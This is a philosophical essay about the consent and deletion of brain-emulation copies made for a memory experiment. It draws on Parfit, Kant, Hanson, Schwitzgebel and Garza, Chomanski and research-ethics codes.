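It is harder to say whether Ines should have expected this *before* the scan. A gambler gives odds because he does not know which card is coming, but Ines knew all the relevant facts, namely that one woman would go home and 100 would not. If identity follows the body, she could be certain of going home. If identity branches, the question of where she would wake has no single answer, and there may be no outcome for her to assign odds to.

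The laboratory needs to write an honest consent form even if it can't solve this puzzle. It claims to have the agreement of 101 women, the original and her 100 copies. For the copies, the important facts are that they will wake as software, that most will find their memories altered, and that the staff will delete them the same afternoon. A form that describes the copies as things the laboratory will make, and tells "you" to allow half a day for the scan, informs only the original.

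Lewis's account explains what goes wrong if Ines signs such a form. He considers someone who wants to survive and does not know that he is about to divide. The "me" in that wish refers to nobody in particular, because two persons are having the thought and each takes himself to be the only one. Similarly, when Ines thinks "I agree to be scanned and go home", no copy thereby agrees to tests and deletion. Lewis adds that such a person must also have a plural wish, that at least one of us survive, even if he has never thought of it. But informed consent, unlike a wish, cannot be unconscious, because people are informed so that they can consider the terms.

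Ines might sign a form that told her everything. Lewis describes a kind of survival insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber. From time to time a machine records your mind, and if you have a fatal accident, doctors play the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Anyone who would find this reassuring mainly wants at least one of the persons who share her present to survive. If Ines felt this way, she could sign calmly, knowing that one of the 101 would go home.

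The wish that at least one of us survive comes true however the laboratory treats the other 100, so it can hardly make that treatment permissible. The wish also dates from before the split. Once a copy is running, she no longer shares her thoughts with the woman who goes home, and she can hope that she herself will survive, not just that one of them will.

### How far one signature stretches

The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, is written as an encyclopaedia article from the future. Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, lets researchers scan his brain in 2031, producing the first runnable scan of a human brain. He is glad to help with the early work. Later, other people share and run the file without his permission, and American courts decide that he has no right to control it. Strangers put his copies to work on dull or unpleasant tasks. They have learned to tell each new copy that the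 date is soon after the scan, because the copies cooperate best when they believe they are taking part in the early research.

The story is a good counterexample to the fourth step, though it is not evidence of what laboratories would do. Every copy of Acevedo remembers volunteering and starts with the intention to help, which the people who run him exploit. Yet he never agreed to the work they give him. An agreement covers particular uses, and a copy's memory of making it does not extend it to new ones.

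The title recalls a photograph of Lena Forsén, who posed for *Playboy* in 1972. Engineers scanned part of the picture the following year, and researchers used it for decades to test image-processing methods, though she had agreed only to appear in a magazine.

The defender can repair the fourth step by requiring the agreement to specify the use. If Ines signed a form for 100 copies, one edit and three hours, it does not cover a copy that the laboratory starts next year for a study of pain, however willing that copy feels when she wakes. The repair also deals with the worry about adding signatories, since a new copy may have signed a form that does not cover her.

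### Whether Ines could bind her copies

The form might also have included the sentence "If a copy of me asks to stop, carry on." People sometimes arrange for others to ignore their later wishes. Parfit's 1973 paper describes a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He is afraid that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later he does ask. Parfit suggests that she may well feel unable to agree, because she made her promise to the young man she married, and the cynical man now asking is at most that man's later self.

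Ines's case differs from the Russian's because her reluctant copy has been running for only two hours and still has the ideals she started with, whereas the Russian has changed over many years and lost the ideals he regarded as essential to him. If the copy is closely enough connected with Ines for the signature to be hers, she can cancel what she signed, including the sentence about carrying on, just as Ines could have done. Parfit notes that most of us think a person of sound mind can always release others from their commitments to her. If the connection is too weak for her to cancel the agreement, it is also too weak for the agreement to be hers. In either case, the laboratory cannot use the agreement to override her objection.

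Parfit allows for cases in which something clouds a person's judgement. You may refuse a smoker who begs for cigarettes if he earlier asked you to, and Odysseus's crew were right to leave him tied to the mast. But nothing suggests that two hours of memory tests cloud anyone's judgement to that degree. If anything, the copy knows more than Ines did when she signed, since the copy has found out what the tests are like and perhaps how the edit feels.

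Medicine has a closer parallel in the advance research directive, which lets people in the early stages of dementia say what studies they are willing to join once they can no longer decide. The philosophical dispute about advance directives largely concerns treatment, and it began with a real patient called Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease and seemed thoroughly happy. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin imagined that such a woman had, years earlier, formally refused life-saving treatment in the event of dementia. He argued that doctors should respect the refusal because it expressed her view of what made her whole life good, and she could no longer form such a view. Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should attend to the patient's current interests, and that people who sign directives may know little about the condition they are deciding for.

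Dutch courts reached a result consistent with Dworkin's view when they acquitted a doctor who had ended the life of a woman with advanced dementia in 2016. The woman had asked for euthanasia in a written directive. While the doctor was giving the injection, she stirred and tried to get up, and her family held her down.

Even this gives the laboratory no precedent, because Dworkin and the Dutch courts both relied on the patient having lost the ability to decide. Neither held that an earlier decision overrides the present refusal of someone who can still reason. Research ethics is also stricter than the law on euthanasia. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, researchers should respect the dissent even of subjects who cannot give consent. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires researchers to withdraw a person who lacks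 capacity as soon as she indicates in any way that she wants to leave, though they may continue a treatment if stopping it would seriously endanger her health. The reluctant copy can not only indicate that she wants to leave but also explain why.

The laboratory's edit impaired 90 of the copies, but a person with a poor working memory can usually still tell that she wants to stop. The laboratory would therefore have trouble arguing that these copies resemble patients with dementia. It also caused the impairment, and if that entitled it to rely on the earlier signature, it could invalidate any refusal by editing the subject first.

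### If the copy is a different person

The argument so far assumes that the copy herself signed. Suppose instead that she is a different person who woke this morning with Ines's memories. If surgeons implanted in a man his brother's memory of signing a lease, he would remember signing it but would not owe any rent. The defender may object that this is a poor comparison because the copy has all of Ines's memories and her character, not just one memory. Ordinary opinion does not help much here. According to UC Santa Barbara, a study led by the psychologist John Protzko found that people disagree about whether obligations such as debts follow a mind that moves to a new body.

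If the copy is a different person from Ines, then Ines resembles a tissue donor. A donor's consent can be enough when nobody else is involved. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, describe a chatbot that Strasser and others made by training a language model on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's works. Dennett agreed on condition that no third party had access to the chatbot and that it did not outlive him. He died in 2024, and the team deleted it. Philosophers who knew his work had found it hard to tell the chatbot's answers from his, but it was an imitation of him and not an emulation, and there was no second person whose consent was needed.

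Brain tissue grown in a dish is a harder case. In November 2025, scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates met at Asilomar in California to discuss neural organoids, small clusters of brain tissue grown from human stem cells. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* notes that donors usually give broad consent, which lets researchers decide how to use the cells. Participants questioned whether this was still enough. Some donors who support stem-cell research in general might object to growing brain tissue. Others might accept tissue in a dish but object to transplanting it into an animal's brain, and others might object to using living neurons as computer components. Asking donors about every possible use could make research unworkable, but vague consent might not respect them. The participants reached no consensus on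 where to draw the line.

They also discussed donors who fear that an organoid will keep their memories or some part of their identity. The report calls this fear scientifically implausible and raises the question of how a consent form should deal with it. An emulation, however, is supposed to keep the donor's memories and identity. If broad consent is doubtful for organoids, which remember nothing, it is much more doubtful for emulations.

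More important for Ines's copies, the report separates what donors should know from what we might owe to the organoid. The most complex organoids have one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee, and the participants thought them unlikely to be conscious. But they asked whether an organoid that did develop higher capacities would be owed duties in its own right. The donor's consent could not settle this, because she can give away only what is hers. *Are human embryos Kantian persons?* argues that by "humanity" Kant meant the capacity for reason, not a biological category. On that reading, the donor's consent covers cells and data, but anything that grows out of them has a separate claim once it can reason.

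Parents can enrol their children in some research because a child cannot yet decide, and ethics committees limit the risks parents may accept. A parent cannot agree to a study that ends in the child's death, or volunteer an adult daughter for research. If Ines's copies are her descendants, they are adults, so she cannot consent for them as a parent.

### If the copy is Ines

Suppose, finally, that the copies are Ines and that all of them are content. Her consent then counts, but so do any limits Kant's rule sets on what she may do to herself. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says that disposing of oneself as a mere means to some optional end degrades humanity in one's own person. He therefore thought it wrong to sell a tooth for transplanting into someone else's mouth, or to be castrated to make an easier living as a singer, and he had some doubts about selling one's hair.

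By that standard Ines seems to act wrongly, since she has arranged for the laboratory to destroy 100 reasoning beings, each of them herself, for a memory study. A stronger argument that the copies are Ines, and that her consent therefore covers them, also makes it clearer that she is disposing of herself.

Ines can reply that Kant's objection to suicide does not obviously apply, because she is still alive that evening with her reason intact. On this view the copies are more like her hair than her life. But unlike hair, each copy can deliberate, make a promise and see why she should keep it, and these abilities are what Kant wanted to protect. The survival of another person with the same abilities would not normally excuse destroying a copy.

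Many philosophers doubt that there are duties to oneself at all. Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that if I owed myself a duty, I could release myself from it whenever I liked, so it would not bind me. Kant had seen this problem and answered that a human being stands on both sides of the duty, as a rational being who imposes the obligation and as a natural being who is under it. Those who find this answer obscure may still worry about Ines, because after the split her case no longer looks like the one Singer described. The woman who signed has split into 101, and the one who got home safely cannot release the laboratory from what it owes the others.

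Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, reaches a similar result without relying on Kant. He thinks that great imprudence need not be irrational, because our links with our distant future are weak, but that we should regard it as morally wrong. The way we treat our future selves is then open to the same kind of criticism as the way we treat other people. His argument does not apply straightforwardly to the copies, since their links with Ines are as strong as such links can be. But if she signs away their lives for a small fee, it is hard to see why she should escape this criticism just because the harm comes this afternoon rather than in forty years.

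Kant did not forbid all self-sacrifice. He left open whether a man who throws himself to certain death to save his country is guilty of killing himself, and few people now think worse of a volunteer who accepts some risk in a drug trial. The rule might therefore allow Ines to offer her copies for an afternoon of tests, provided that the laboratory stored them afterwards. Kant was firmer about agreements to give up one's standing as a person. He argued that no one can make herself a slave by contract, because she would cease to be a person, and only a person can be a party to a contract. John Stuart Mill, who rejected most of Kant's ethics, also thought such contracts should not be enforced. The instruction to the laboratory to ignore any copy who objects is an agreement to give up one's standing as a person, though it lasts only three hours.

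It is less certain that Ines's consent covers deletion. She can say that erasing one of her many continuations does not end anyone's life, and if that is true, Kant's argument about suicide does not apply. But then the deletion is permissible because it kills nobody, and her signed consent does very little to justify it.

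## The view that the copy's own consent is what counts

If Ines cannot agree on behalf of her copies, the laboratory can ask them. It could start each copy unedited, tell her that she is a copy, explain the edit, the test and the deletion, and give her time to think. Only copies who agreed would take the test. On this view, the research is permissible if every copy who takes part has agreed to it while running and in full knowledge of the facts.

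The view does not depend on any theory of personal identity, because a copy confirms what she signed if she is Ines and speaks for herself if she is somebody else. It also explains why the laboratory wrongs the uninformed copy, who never had the chance to say no, and the seven who ask to stop. But the laboratory would have to change its plan and ask the 90 copies before editing their working memory. Otherwise, they would have to decide with a memory that it had already altered, and they could not refuse the edit. Being started is the only step that no copy can agree to in advance, because until then there is nobody to ask.

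### What a refusal achieves

O'Neill's test, on which people consent to a use only if they could prevent it by refusing, is a fair one to apply here. A copy who refuses the memory test does not take it, so those who take it could have refused. Deletion is different if the laboratory also deletes the copies who refuse. Each copy will then be deleted by the evening whatever she answers, so a willing copy's agreement does not help to justify her deletion. A condemned man may tell the warden that he is ready, and mean it, but nobody thinks that this makes the execution permissible.

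What a copy gains or loses by refusing the test depends on when the laboratory deletes her. If it does so at once, she loses the three hours that a willing copy gets, and the staff are in effect asking whether she would rather take a test or stop existing now. She might say yes just to have the afternoon. If the laboratory lets her run until the others have finished, she loses nothing by refusing and can spend the three hours as she likes, perhaps on a letter to Ines. Her answer about the test is then freer, but she still has no say over deletion unless the laboratory will keep her, running or in storage, when she asks it to.

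In 1721 the surgeon Charles Maitland tested smallpox inoculation on six prisoners at Newgate who were waiting to hang. They agreed in return for their freedom, and all six survived and were released. People in that position may not choose freely, but the offer at least gave them a way to live. The laboratory's offer gives a copy only three hours. The courts had also condemned the prisoners for reasons unrelated to inoculation, whereas the laboratory creates the alternative that makes its offer look attractive. It therefore cannot defend the terms of that offer by saying that the copy was willing to accept them.

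Research codes protect the right to leave as well as the right to refuse. In 1947 the judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg set out ten principles for experiments on human beings, now known as the Nuremberg Code. Under the ninth, a subject should be "at liberty to bring the experiment to an end" if he has reached a physical or mental state in which going on seems impossible to him. The current version of the Declaration of Helsinki, from 2024, requires researchers to tell potential participants that they may refuse, or withdraw their consent "at any time without reprisal", and this right does not depend on what state they are in. The laboratory would therefore have to let the seven copies leave under the Declaration even if they were only tired, while under the Nuremberg Code it might argue that tiredness was not enough.

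It is less clear what letting them go would mean. Both codes assume that someone who leaves an experiment has somewhere to go. A volunteer who walks out of a residential drug trial loses her bed at the clinic, but this is not a punishment, because she has a home. The copy remembers a home too, but Ines is living in it. If the laboratory deletes a copy as soon as she withdraws, it may only want the machine back, not to punish her. She still loses the rest of the afternoon because she withdrew, and any copy who knows this has a reason to stay in the experiment.

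The Nuremberg Code also limits what consent can do. Its fifth principle rules out experiments that researchers have reason to believe will cause death or disabling injury, except perhaps when the doctors themselves are also subjects. If deletion is death, the experiment breaks this principle even with a hundred willing copies. (A researcher who scanned herself might try to claim the exception, but her copies would be the ones who died.)

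### How far a copy depends on the people who run her

*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) takes a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. B is vulnerable to A if and only if (i) B lacks something she needs to flourish, (ii) she can get it only from A, and (iii) A is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats this as the extreme case and allows for degrees. B is less vulnerable if she could get the thing from several independent people, if it matters less to her, or if rules limit A's freedom to refuse.

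A copy is extremely dependent on the laboratory. She needs a computer to exist, only the laboratory can run her, and nothing in its plan limits its freedom to stop. Anyone with access to the machine could also alter her, or copy her again without her noticing. Chomanski compares emulations to very small children, except that they have adult minds and may never outgrow their dependence. Adults sometimes choose to depend on others for their survival, as air passengers do, but an emulation has no such choice because she is dependent from the moment she exists.

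A copy depends on the laboratory staff to keep her running, so she has an obvious reason to please them, even if they would never threaten her. This affects how much her agreement is worth. The Declaration of Helsinki deals with milder cases, such as a doctor who wants to enrol her own patients in a study, by requiring that an independent person seek the patients' consent. The laboratory could bring in an outsider too, but the copy would still depend on the staff after the outsider left.

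Chomanski does not rule out making emulations. He imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects. The child will have an indestructible implant that only Balthasar can control. By pressing a button, he will be able to change her moods, intelligence or personality, or kill her. It is permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone reliably does what justice requires, but not in a world of sadists. The permissibility of accepting therefore depends largely on what people are likely to do with their power, which in the real world depends on the institutions that restrain them.

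Chomanski doubts most of the obvious ways to protect emulations. Interest groups could capture a licensing system. Several studies have found that child protection investigations have no effect on children's wellbeing, and there is little solid evidence that review boards for human research protect its subjects. Sandberg has suggested that emulations should own the hardware they run on, but officials would have to enforce this, and they are no more likely than scientists to behave well. Chomanski puts more hope in competition. Emulations who earned money could pay rival agencies to protect them, or choose which country to belong to, and agencies and governments would then profit by treating them well.

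This might suit emulations with careers. Ines's copies have no income, three hours to live and no way of leaving the machine. But Chomanski adds in a note that if emulation preserves personal identity, people could hire an agency before the scan to protect their emulated lives. Ines could do this, and it would hardly matter whether the copies were her, since people also take out insurance for their children. An agency with its own computers, and the right to move any copy who asked, would give each copy a second source of what she needs. On Chomanski's scale, that makes her less vulnerable to the laboratory. The protection would be expensive for a single afternoon, because each copy needs tens of thousands of chips.

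### Starting again until a copy agrees

Suppose the laboratory asks every copy, tests those who agree and deletes those who refuse. If only one copy in five agrees, the laboratory can no longer claim that an uninformed copy would very probably have said yes. But it can still get the 100 willing subjects it wants by starting more copies.

Let *p* be the chance that a newly started copy agrees, and *E* the average number of starts needed to get one who does. The laboratory makes one start, and with probability 1 − *p* that copy refuses and the laboratory needs another *E* starts on average. So *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*. If *p* = 1/5, the laboratory makes an average of five starts for each willing subject and deletes an average of four refusers. To get a hundred willing subjects, it deletes about 400 refusers, with a standard deviation of about 45.

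| Share of copies who agree | Average starts for 100 willing subjects | Average number of deleted refusers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 111 | 11 |
| 1 in 2 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 in 5 | 500 | 400 |
| 1 in 20 | 2,000 | 1,900 |

As long as *p* is above zero, the laboratory will eventually get its hundred consenting copies. Each copy who refuses keeps herself out of the test, but the refusals together cannot stop the experiment and only increase the number of copies the laboratory has to make.

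Deleting copies who refuse and restarting until enough consent is not necessarily wrong. Researchers who approach 500 people to find 100 volunteers do no wrong to the 400 who decline, because those people go home. If deletion does a copy no serious harm, restarting is the same kind of recruitment. But if deletion kills her, a laboratory that needs 100 subjects would kill 100 copies if it asked none of them, and 500 if it asked each one and 400 refused. A rule meant to protect copies would then cause five times as many deaths. To avoid this, a defender of the view has to say that copies who refuse must be offered something better than deletion.

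If the program is deterministic and the staff say the same words to every copy at the same moment, all the copies will give the same answer. If one in five agrees, the difference must come from chance, either in the emulation (real synapses are unreliable too) or in how the staff happen to explain things. The copy who agrees and the four who refuse have the same values, memories and information about the test.

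A hundred agreements from Ines's copies are therefore less informative than a hundred from strangers, because every copy shares any misunderstanding Ines has about deletion and any difficulty she has saying no to scientists. If the answers of *n* people all have the same correlation *r* with one another, their average is as informative about the wider population as the answers of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. For 100 copies with *r* = 0.9, that is about 1.1 people. If chance affects the answers enough to lower *r* to 0.5, it is still only about two. So although the copies' answers are excellent evidence of how someone like Ines responds to this question, they are poor evidence of whether the laboratory's terms are fair.

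Each copy's agreement is supposed to permit what the laboratory does to her, and it could do so even if it were no guide to what anyone else would choose. But the other copies' refusals are evidence of how settled her agreement is. When four women with the same values and the same information refuse, the fifth woman's agreement looks less like her settled view and more like luck. People are entitled to decide close questions on impulse, but when a choice is irreversible we usually want to know that the answer is stable. Oregon's assisted-dying law, for example, normally requires two spoken requests at least 15 days apart. A laboratory that restarts after every refusal does the reverse, because it acts on the first agreement however many refusals came before it.

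The laboratory could also learn from the refusals how to ask the question. In Bradley and Saad's example, OpenMind tries different starting states on Emma and finds that she does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday. Ines's laboratory could find the wording, tone of voice and moment that make her copies most likely to agree. It could do this without telling any of them anything false, but each new copy would face an interviewer who had practised on hundreds of women exactly like her.

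### Editing a copy until she is willing

The number of refusers falls quickly as *p* rises. An edit that made four copies in five agree would reduce the number from 400 to 25, and one that made them all agree would reduce it to zero. Researchers troubled by the deletions might even think it kinder to edit the copies.

Some philosophers see nothing wrong with making people who want to serve. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Steve Petersen argues that we may design robots as intelligent as we are to want to serve human ends, against the common view that such servants would be slaves. He returns to the worry about slavery in *Designing People to Serve*, where, as Bradley and Saad report, he imagines a "Person-o-matic" that makes artificial people to any specification. He thinks it is permissible to order one who wants above all to serve us.

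Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, note that his defence appeals to two kinds of moral theory. Utilitarians have little reason to object if the servants enjoy their work. And if the servants still want to serve after reasoning well about their long-term interests, they seem to choose their lives as autonomously as a person who washes dishes for a living and likes it.

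Schwitzgebel and Garza nevertheless reject it. Their clearest counterexample is a talking cow that recommends its own rump to restaurant diners and looks forward to becoming steak. The cow has the mental capacities of a person, so its life is worth more than a meal, but its designers have made it unable to see this. They are to blame for its lack of self-respect. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, extends the objection to all servants designed to delight in serving. He compares designing them to creating a master race and a race of slaves.

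Another of their cases, Sun Probe, is harder. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose overriding wish is to plunge into the Sun and send back scientific data until it dissolves. It knows that its makers designed it to want this, it approves, and it dies in ecstasy. Schwitzgebel and Garza admit to finding something beautiful in the case. Sun Probe does not rank itself below any other person, and a passionate human scientist might give her life for the same discoveries. But Schwitzgebel and Garza would object on grounds of self-respect if the mission were trivial, such as testing the temperature of a can of soda.

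A memory study falls between the Sun case and the soda case. A treatment for dementia would be worth a great deal, but each copy contributes only one afternoon's answers to one of the many studies needed to develop it. The laboratory could also get her answers without deleting her, so a copy who was happy to die to save the staff disk space would be rather like the cow.

Schwitzgebel and Garza object mainly to how Sun Probe came to have its desires. They compare it with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, starts with childish values and slowly matures into a solar scientist. Second Probe ends up wanting exactly what Sun Probe wants and flies into the Sun for the same reasons, but its choice is more its own because it had years to consider other ways of living. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that anyone who makes a being with a human capacity to reflect on its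 values owes it an extended opportunity to explore and perhaps change them.

An unedited copy who agrees to the test resembles Second Probe. Her values come from the whole of Ines's life, and nobody chose them for the experiment. If the laboratory edits a copy to make her willing, she is in one respect worse off than Sun Probe, which never wanted anything else, because she started with Ines's values and the laboratory overwrote some of them so that she would agree.

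Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, discusses a similar example from Alfred Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth is not, though she is thriving in her own way. The dean then hypnotises Beth and turns her into Ann's psychological twin. The two women now have much the same motives, but it is natural to say that Ann governs herself and Beth largely does not. Bales infers that autonomy depends partly on how people acquired their desires.

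He himself objects to creating beings who, from the moment they exist, want only to serve, and he sets aside brainwashing that replaces earlier desires. He argues that creating such servants would impair their autonomy because all their desires derive from someone else's. They want to vacuum, for instance, because a human wants a clean room. He thinks this gives us a strong reason not to create them, though other reasons could outweigh it. The argument applies only partly to an edited copy, since most of what she wants has nothing to do with the laboratory. Beth's case is much closer to hers, and it is harder to excuse, because Beth was already a person with her own aims when the dean intervened.

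Bradley and Saad raise what they call the start-up problem, which would remain even if the history of our desires did not matter. If OpenMind engineers Emma's consent, the consent comes after the engineering and so cannot authorise it. They add that researchers need stronger evidence of consent when a treatment would ordinarily do serious harm and is not for the person's own benefit, just as doctors need stronger evidence from someone giving a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having routine care. And if someone's mind changes drastically after she agrees, her earlier agreement does not show that she still agrees.

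Ines's laboratory could avoid the start-up problem because, unlike OpenMind, it begins with a competent adult. It could start an unedited copy and ask whether she will accept an edit that makes her content to finish the test. Patients do something similar when they accept a general anaesthetic, knowing they will be unable to object during the operation. But stopping an operation halfway may be dangerous, whereas stopping a memory test is safe. The edit would also make the copy's right to withdraw useless by taking away her ability to want to withdraw. Patients get their judgement back when they wake, but the copy would never recover this ability if the laboratory deleted her at the end.

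### Whether upbringing is any different

A defender of editing can reply that nobody authorises the process that forms their own values. Perhaps Ines's parents taught her to be helpful and praised her when she was, which made her the kind of woman who volunteers for research. She could not have agreed to this upbringing. If her consent is still valid, it is not obvious why an edited copy's consent should count for less.

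Petersen makes a related point about labradors, which people have bred to enjoy fetching. Bales answers that labradors have many other desires, and that they often want to keep fetching after their owners no longer want them to. A labrador also lacks the sophisticated agency that makes a person's autonomy so important.

Bales considers two ways of separating acceptable from unacceptable influences on human beings. On Mele's account, an influence during someone's creation is unacceptable if it is compulsive, meaning that it leaves her with a desire so deep that she is practically unable to shed it. People may be born with a few such desires, for food and warmth, but they have many others that they could lose. Bales prefers to call an influence illegitimate if it shows a lack of respect for the person's agency. The laws of physics cannot show such disrespect, and parents can influence a child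 without showing it.

Some parents, however, do shape a child's desires for their own convenience, much as the laboratory shapes a copy's. A farmer who wants someone to take over the farm might raise his son from infancy to want nothing else. At thirty the son does want it, and a bank may reasonably take him at his word when he asks for a loan to buy a tractor. If consent were worthless whenever somebody had shaped the person who gave it, the bank would have to turn him away.

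But if the son later complains that he never had a chance to want anything else, the farmer can't reasonably answer that his son always seemed willing. An agreement can be good enough for other people to rely on without excusing the person who manufactured the willingness behind it. The laboratory is in the farmer's position, not the bank's, and would still be if it paid another company to do the editing.

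The son also had thirty years to meet people who did not farm, and he could have left. An edited copy has three hours, and she spends them on the task the laboratory has made her want. The reply about upbringing is more persuasive when the influence is slight. Researchers who give volunteers coffee and a comfortable chair probably make them more agreeable, and nobody thinks this spoils their consent. An edit with no more effect than that might be equally innocent, but it would not turn many refusers into volunteers.

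### Consent by an ethics committee

The American entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt calls digital copies of people "mindclones". In *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, she argues that an ethics committee or a guardian could consent to starting a mindclone on its behalf, just as parents may agree to experimental treatment for a newborn. Whoever consents must have the mindclone's best interests in mind and must not be concerned mainly with the success of the experiment.

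Rothblatt would have the committee approve the work in stages. Developers would first build reasoning, feelings and the original's memories as separate modules, which she thinks would not be conscious until connected. The first approval would let developers connect a small part of each module briefly, much as the first trial of a drug uses a very small dose. If there was no sign of pain or fear, later approvals would allow more. If instruments detected a serious problem, the staff would promptly put the mindclone to sleep. Ines's copies are not built from such modules and would wake all at once, but the laboratory could still begin with one copy and a short run.

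(Rothblatt also offers a simpler solution, that the original's consent is enough because she and the mindclone are the same person, but this runs into the same trouble as Ines's signature.)

A committee could approve starting a copy, the one step she cannot agree to in advance. But its authority over her would end within minutes of her starting, as a guardian's does when a patient recovers from a coma. After that, neither the committee nor Ines could agree to the test or the deletion for her.

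Even starting the experiment would be hard to approve under Rothblatt's own condition, because neither the edit to a copy's working memory nor her deletion does her any good. Rothblatt expects the authorities to want the researchers either to manage the end of the experiment "gracefully" or to continue the mindclone's life. A guardian who was on the copy's side would ask what "gracefully" meant, and would probably insist that the laboratory keep running any copy who wanted to go on. A real committee might not be so firm. Many review boards belong to the institution whose research they review, so the laboratory's own institution could be the one appointing the copies' guardian.

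## The view that deleting a short-lived copy is closer to forgetting than to killing

Much of the difficulty in asking the copies for consent is that deletion seems to kill every copy who refuses. Some writers on emulation doubt that deleting a copy after a few hours kills anyone. They think Ines loses an afternoon, as she might lose an evening after too much wine, but nobody dies.

### Spurs

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) predicts what society would be like if emulations, which he calls ems, became cheap enough to do nearly all the work. Most would be temporary. At the start of a working day, an em would make a copy, which Hanson calls a spur, to do one task and then end or retire. Many spurs would last about an hour. They would cut the cost of a task to a half or a third because they wouldn't need to rest for the next day, but nobody would keep what they learned.

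In a 2017 talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson describes an em plumber who remembers twenty years of working only two hours a day. In fact, he ran as a thousand copies every day. Each copy did a two-hour job, and only one went on to the next morning.

To explain how spurs would feel about this, Hanson asks his audience to imagine starting a party by taking a drug that will stop them from remembering it. Late in the evening, a guest could think that she is about to die, because the woman who wakes tomorrow won't remember what she is doing now. Or she could think that she will go on tomorrow and just won't remember the party. A spur can likewise see herself as a new creature with a short life, or as part of a larger creature that will not remember this part.

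Hanson expects ems to see deleting a short-lived copy as closer to forgetting than to killing because this view will help them get along, "not because it's philosophically correct". He told Andy Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that he tries to be "positive and not normative", meaning that he describes rather than judges, and that he had struggled with how ems would feel about copies of themselves. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, explains why the attitude could spread even if it were mistaken. Ems who don't mind ending will volunteer for short tasks and outcompete those who do mind.

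The plumber's experience should not reassure him much either. He remembers about 7,300 days, and he was the copy who went on at the end of each one. Over the same years about 7.3 million copies of him ended, and he has no memory of their last minutes. Out of habit, he may expect each evening to wake the next day, but only one in a thousand of the copies alive that evening will.

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, criticises the book in a review for Econlib. He complains that Hanson claims to leave the philosophy of mind aside but builds everything on the assumption that ems are as human as we are. Anyone who asks whether copies can be merely used already shares that assumption. Caplan also wonders why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He thinks the book makes ems' lives sound too pleasant. Hanson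 says that ems need not suffer pain or sudden unexpected death, and Caplan replies that their makers could threaten them with both. Hanson answers that modern employers hardly ever use pain to motivate people. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if employers did, but Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and the fear of execution made them work very hard.

Caplan does not discuss spurs, but his point about selection applies to them. If employers choose to copy people who don't mind ending, the spurs' calm reflects that choice, and we can learn little about death from it. In the exchange about threats, Hanson counts an unexpected death as something bad that ems can avoid, so a spur's calm seems to depend on her having known the plan and accepted it. The uninformed copy, who expects to be home for dinner, neither knew the plan nor accepted it.

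### What a backup preserves

Hanson predicts that ems will accept deletion, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a reason to think they would be right. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he traces much of morality to a basic revulsion at irreplaceable loss, which would explain why people hate murder, the hunting of species to extinction and the burning of the Library of Alexandria. If other copies of an emulated brain exist, a deleted one can be restored from backup, so deleting it seems "at worst like property damage". He conjectures that biological brains cannot be backed up this way, so his reasoning would not excuse killing Ines.

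Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, reaches a similar position through his view of personal identity. He has argued that a person's memories, not the point of view from which she experiences the world, make her the particular person she is. Deleting a copy after three hours destroys only three hours of memories that exist nowhere else. Many people who preserve brains for later revival also look for identity in stored information. In a survey by McKenzie and colleagues, 17 of 21 respondents said that traceable connections between neurons would convince them that a preserved brain still held most long-term memories and whatever else is critical to identity. McKenzie and colleagues add that such information can be lost gradually, since some memories might survive when others do not.

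In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel asks whether death would then also be a matter of degree. He imagines a woman, Shriya, who is restored from a backup at 35. If the backup is ten years old, she returns as she was at 25. If it dates from when she was five, the restoration is much more like death, because the new Shriya would probably grow into a very different person. On such a scale, losing three hours is almost harmless.

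Aaronson's remark fits an exact duplicate better than it fits Ines's copies. The scan can bring back the woman who lay down this morning, but not the reluctant copy, who has since decided that she wants no more of the tests. The remark also concerns the loss to the world. Burning the only manuscript of a poem is worse than burning one of a thousand printed copies, because people can still read the poem. But being the one destroyed may matter a great deal to a person, as it cannot to a book. If a murderer secretly scanned his victim at lunch, shot her at three and started a copy from the scan at four, her friends might find little missing except her memory of the afternoon. She could still have pleaded with him at three, and it is not obvious that he could have answered her by pointing to the scan.

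### Three hours under sedation

The comparison with forgetting is easiest to test with a real drug. Before a colonoscopy, doctors often give patients midazolam, a sedative that doesn't always put them to sleep. Some patients talk, follow instructions or complain during the procedure and remember none of it afterwards. If the laboratory had given Ines a drug like this and run the three hours of tests on her instead of a copy, she would have gone home with no memory of them, and nobody would say that a woman had died.

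A defender of the laboratory can argue that using a copy, rather than having Ines take the tests and forget them, changes only the schedule. Either way, someone with Ines's memories takes the tests, and the Ines who goes to bed that night remembers the morning but not the tests. Using a copy is if anything more convenient for Ines, because she can stay at home that afternoon.

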